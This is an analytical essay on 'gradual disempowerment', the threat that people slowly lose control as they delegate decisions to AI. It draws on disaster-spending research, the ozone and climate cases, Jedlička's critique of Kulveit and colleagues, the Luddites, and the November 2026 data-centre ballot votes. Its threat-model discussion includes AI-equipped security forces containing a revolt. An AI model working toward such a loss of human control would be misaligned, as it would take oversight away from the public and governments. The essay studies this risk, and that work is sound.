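Healy and Malhotra compared disaster spending, disaster damage and votes in American counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

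Yet spending on preparedness saved far more than it cost. A 1 per cent increase, which cost $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Projects such as flood walls also keep reducing damage in later cycles. Allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar. This is an average over past projects, and the next project might save less if officials have already funded the most urgent ones.

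The results point at least partly to a cause other than the impatience suggested by "myopic" in the title. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, gained no more votes than preparedness did. When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at money spent in the last year before an election, the results hardly changed, and they concluded that shortsightedness was probably not the cause. That test is weak, because it varies when the government spent the money but not when a flood wall would prevent damage.

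Voters may not have known about the spending. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. They found that 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise disaster prevention over relief, while 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Participants also judged an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster policy. Extra spending on prevention increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief.

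People may judge hypothetical governors more generously than real ones, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American states held 11 referendums that were proposed by legislatures and dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums proposed by legislatures over a similar period. Two more defeats would have put preparedness well below that average, so the results show that voters generally support prevention, but not that they favour it over other measures.

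Gilens and colleagues think the problem is a lack of publicity. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas few people hear about a new flood wall. They also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If this is right, the two studies are compatible, because voters could support prevention when they are told about it but overlook it when a government quietly provides it, failing to notice the safeguard rather than the danger. A minister who kept 400 people trained to run the tax office without AI might get no credit for it, and would do well to advertise the policy or put it to a direct vote.

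### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, use the term "creeping crisis" for a threat to widely shared values or vital systems that develops over time. Smaller incidents give warning of the threat, but the authorities don't respond adequately. Their examples include climate change, antibiotic resistance and the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments.

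On one account, a threat and the attention it gets can grow at different speeds, and attention often jumps because of a single event. The Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Experts had warned for years about organised crime in the Netherlands, but politicians called for a broad response only after the lawyer Derk Wiersum was murdered in 2019. Gradual disempowerment might never produce such an event. A person who loses a benefit because of an AI system's mistake could become famous, but if an office with no human experts left still makes correct decisions, the people it serves have nothing to complain about.

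Partial responses can make things worse. Boin and colleagues note that when officials deal effectively with a symptom, attention may fade while the underlying threat keeps growing. If the benefits office fixes the fault in its AI, the complaints stop, but the office keeps losing its experts.

A society can also recognise a creeping crisis and choose to live with it, because people depend on its cause. Boin and colleagues mention cheap antibiotics, fossil-fuel cars, and big data. None of the four explanations for inaction fully covers this case. It resembles deliberate waiting, but nobody is waiting for evidence. People have decided to keep the benefits, perhaps sensibly and perhaps out of present bias. This may be one of the likelier ways for gradual disempowerment to go unaddressed, because the steps towards it can themselves be benefits.

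These cases can't show how often slow threats go unaddressed. An inadequate response is part of the definition of a creeping crisis, so a slow threat that a government handled well doesn't count as one.

### Greenhouse gases and the ozone layer

A fairer test compares greenhouse gases, which governments have mostly not dealt with, to the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which they have. They make a good pair because both build up in the atmosphere over decades and do harm far from where people release them.

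In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone there blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals it originally covered.

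Scientists began continuously measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide in 1958, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Since then, yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Greenhouse gases | Delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The gases are invisible, but satellite images showed a hole. | Average warming is hard to feel, though people notice heatwaves and floods. | People see single handovers but not the total. |
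| Who pays for action | A few industries and their customers, at modest cost | Almost everyone who uses energy | Organisations that keep human staff, and their customers or taxpayers |
| Who profits from inaction | A few chemical companies, some of which could sell the replacements | Producers of coal, oil and gas, whose main business would shrink | AI companies, and users who save money |
| Substitutes | Companies developed them within years for most uses. | Clean energy was expensive for decades and is now often cheap. | People can do the work until their skills fade. |
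| Enforcement | Members may not trade the chemicals with non-members. | The main treaties have no comparable penalty. | No treaty limits delegation across the economy. |

The costs and benefits explain much of the difference. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion. It estimated the benefit at well over $1 trillion even if no other country took part, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would therefore gain by acting alone, so it had no collective action problem. The ban on trade with non-members gave other countries a reason to join, and a fund paid for by richer countries helped poorer ones switch.

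Good measurement also helped enforcement. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Air samples can reveal cheating that doesn't appear in a factory's records, but there is no equivalent test for delegation to AI.

The ozone treaty is evidence that people can respond to a slow and invisible harm. Governments signed it before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and when most of the cancers they wanted to prevent were decades away. But action was cheap, so the case doesn't show that governments would overcome uncertainty or present bias if action were expensive.

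Different explanations fit climate change at different times. A failure to notice might account for inaction in the 1960s, but not in the decades since governments signed the UN climate convention. A failure to coordinate fits the later period best. Each country bears the whole cost of its own emissions cuts and gets only a small part of the benefit. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but Canada faced no penalty when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Players in the laboratory climate games fail in much the same way.

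Britain's plan to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars also shows signs of deferral. The original date was 2030, and in 2023 the government moved it to 2035. A new government later restored 2030. We would expect present-biased ministers to postpone the date, but ministers with no present bias might also have done so to win votes.

Some people defended delay by arguing that clean technology would become cheaper, and it did. Solar panels cost roughly 90 per cent less at the end of the 2010s than at the start, partly because countries such as Germany had subsidised them while they were expensive. If every country had waited, prices would have fallen much less.

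Delegation to AI looks more like the climate case than the CFC case on most of these points. It is worse than the climate case in that the people who could do an AI system's work become scarcer over time, whereas clean energy improved while governments delayed. But where the harm is mostly domestic, a government might gain from acting alone, as the United States did with CFCs, which could make delegation easier to address than climate change.

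We can't tell from two famous cases how often slow harms go unaddressed, because people tend to forget the ones that were solved early. Goitre, a swelling of the neck caused by a lack of iodine, was once common in Switzerland and the American Midwest. Producers began adding iodine to salt in the 1920s, and few people there now think about goitre. If societies solved 80 of 100 slow harms early and neglected 20, and historians wrote about 15 of the neglected ones but only five of the others, three-quarters of the recorded cases would be failures, although the true rate would be one in five. The record also leaves out losses so gradual that nobody noticed them, which biases it in the other direction.

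### Jedlička's critique

The climate and ozone cases are about governments, but a slow loss of control could also provoke public resistance. In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave this out. The feedback loops they describe, such as the one between AI profits and lobbying, include nothing that counteracts them, and Jedlička objects that people appear as "relatively static onlookers". He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

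He expects several social processes to interrupt this course of events. People respond to what they think is happening, so workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even when the real cause was a bad business decision. Widespread talk of an approaching catastrophe could also lead people to prevent it.

People can then organise around their interpretations. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy. He compares AI to the printing press, which contributed to the Reformation by spreading arguments that people then fought over. He also thinks today's displaced workers may be better able to organise than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled professionals.

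Jedlička doubts that the same loss of influence would happen everywhere, because countries have different institutions. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's government keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules. Early decisions could also send countries down different paths, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846.

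The last process he describes is psychological. Some people will become attached to AI companions, and others will resent a system that seems to tell them how to live. Psychologists call the second response reactance, an urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. The same product could create both supporters and opponents.

Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity", a point at which society changes so much in expectation of very powerful AI that it redirects the technology, perhaps before such AI exists. Society might stop the technology altogether, or people might ignore the warnings and the technology arrive anyway.

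Jedlička identifies a real gap, because Kulveit and colleagues don't say how likely people are to resist while resistance could still work. They briefly consider a later revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The claim that they expect no response is less fair, since they propose limits on AI's influence and Jedlička acknowledges that they discuss ways to govern AI. Their scenario describes what could happen if such efforts failed, so a prediction that people will resist contradicts it only if the resistance succeeds.

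Jedlička concedes that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that humanity's past escapes from dangerous technologies may reflect survivorship bias, since nobody would be here to study a failure. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Some of the processes he describes could speed up disempowerment, because people who love their AI companions or owe their jobs to AI would defend AI. His argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it leaves open how the conflict would end.

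### The Luddites and the Swing Riots

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed looms and other machines in 1811 and 1812. Some employers around Nottingham raised pay for a while. But Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and a court in York had 17 men hanged in January 1813. Mechanisation continued, and over the following decades hand weaving almost disappeared as a living.

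The Swing Riots began in 1830 among farm labourers in southern England, who smashed the threshing machines that were replacing their main winter work, threshing grain by hand. The courts executed 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Jedlička says the direct impact of such movements was often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots he cites, considered this the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers had little reason to fight for the machines, which saved little money because labour was so cheap, and some farmers sympathised with the rioters.

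Resistance therefore delayed a machine that was barely worth having but had much less effect on the loom, which was very profitable. If AI is cheaper and better than the staff it replaces, resistance will have less effect on it too.

Both episodes support Jedlička's claim that people rarely accept such changes quietly. They are weaker evidence that people can stop the changes, since farms and factories did eventually mechanise. Losing those fights did not permanently reduce British workers' influence. Parliament gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, wages rose, and trade unions became legal and powerful. Factories needed people to run them, and a strike could shut them down. If Duvenaud is right that this need for labour helped to produce democracy, workers might not recover from losing to AI the way they recovered from losing to the power loom.

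### The data-centre votes of November 2026

The largest recent test of public resistance to AI took place on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on data centers. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports votes in thirteen states, so the totals depend on what is counted.

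Voters sided against the data centre industry almost everywhere. Ohio alone had 21 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and other Ohio towns banned data centres outright. Some measures elsewhere were milder. Several votes in Illinois were only advisory, and a Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

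Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 per cent of voters opposed the data centres and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. These were mostly places where somebody already cared enough to organise a vote, so the percentage doesn't represent national opinion. The votes are still evidence against the view that people are passive onlookers.

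The votes are also a counterexample to the worry that companies can buy their way out of regulation. According to Ruddock, a network of groups allied with the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the midterm elections and got little for it. Spending may have more influence where fewer people are watching, for instance when a ministry writes the rules for buying software.

It is much less clear that voters were resisting a loss of control to AI. Most of the evidence suggests they were concerned about water, electricity and noise. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults that summer. In it, 54 per cent thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, 50 per cent for home energy costs and 49 per cent for the quality of life nearby. All three figures had risen by at least 12 points since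 January. These questions didn't cover AI's influence, so they couldn't have detected any worry about it.

In the spring, Gallup asked people who opposed AI data centers near them to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned the strain on resources such as water and energy, and about 22 per cent mentioned quality of life, according to Fortune (2026). Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* concludes that opposition seems to come from these concerns and not from objections to AI itself.

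Other evidence suggests that AI plays some part in the opposition. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, the words opponents used most often were "water", "resources" and "environment", but close to 80 per cent said they had considered all five factors on a list that included AI development. However, people can easily tick everything on a list, and someone who considered AI development could be in favour of it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future.

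Some voters did care about control in a narrower sense. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control among their concerns, and Mahoney connects the votes to a long campaign by Black environmental activists for a say in what companies build in their communities. This is a demand for influence over where a powerful industry puts its machines, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about what people hand over to those machines.

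A town that bans data centres can still use AI running in another state to decide its benefit claims. Local bans may only move construction elsewhere. Wider restrictions could do more, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on new data centres. If enough places paused construction, computing would become scarcer and AI more expensive. But the firms in the delegation game would keep delegating after a modest price rise.

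### Whether resistance would reach delegation

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment thesis can accept nearly everything Jedlička says about conflict. People resist harms they can see, such as a noisy building, a higher electricity bill or a lost job. A government can respond by moving the building, subsidising the bill or paying the worker, without changing who makes the decisions. Visible resistance might even be misleading, because a country with angry debates about AI every week would seem to have the problem under control.

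Jedlička mentions creative workers who have gone on strike over AI. In 2023, Hollywood film and television writers stopped work for nearly five months and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. The contract still let writers choose to use it if the studio agreed. If most writers found AI useful, their profession could come to depend on it without anyone breaking the contract.

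The writers won because studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may take this leverage away. On this view, the long record of successful protest comes from a time when protesters had something to withhold, so it may be a poor guide to what happens once they don't. Resistance would need to come early, when most people are still enjoying the benefits and have the least reason to resist.

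The weakness in this reply is that the data-centre campaigns won at the ballot box, where an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, so voters had power even with nothing to withhold from the technology companies. As long as governments count votes honestly and obey the results, citizens could restrict delegation itself, for example by guaranteeing everyone an appeal to a human official or by requiring the tax office to show each year that it can work without AI. Defenders of the reply would have to explain why elections would stop working before citizens used them this way.

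They would also have to keep the thesis testable. If they treat quiet as evidence that people are disempowered and protest as evidence that people are missing the point, no public reaction could count against it. A fair test would compare how fast councils, schools and courts hand decisions to AI in places that have restricted data centres and in similar places that haven't. If delegation were slower in the places with restrictions, Jedlička would have good evidence that opposition to visible harms spreads to less visible ones. If it were equally fast in both, the restrictions would have kept out data centres but done little to slow the delegation of decisions to AI.
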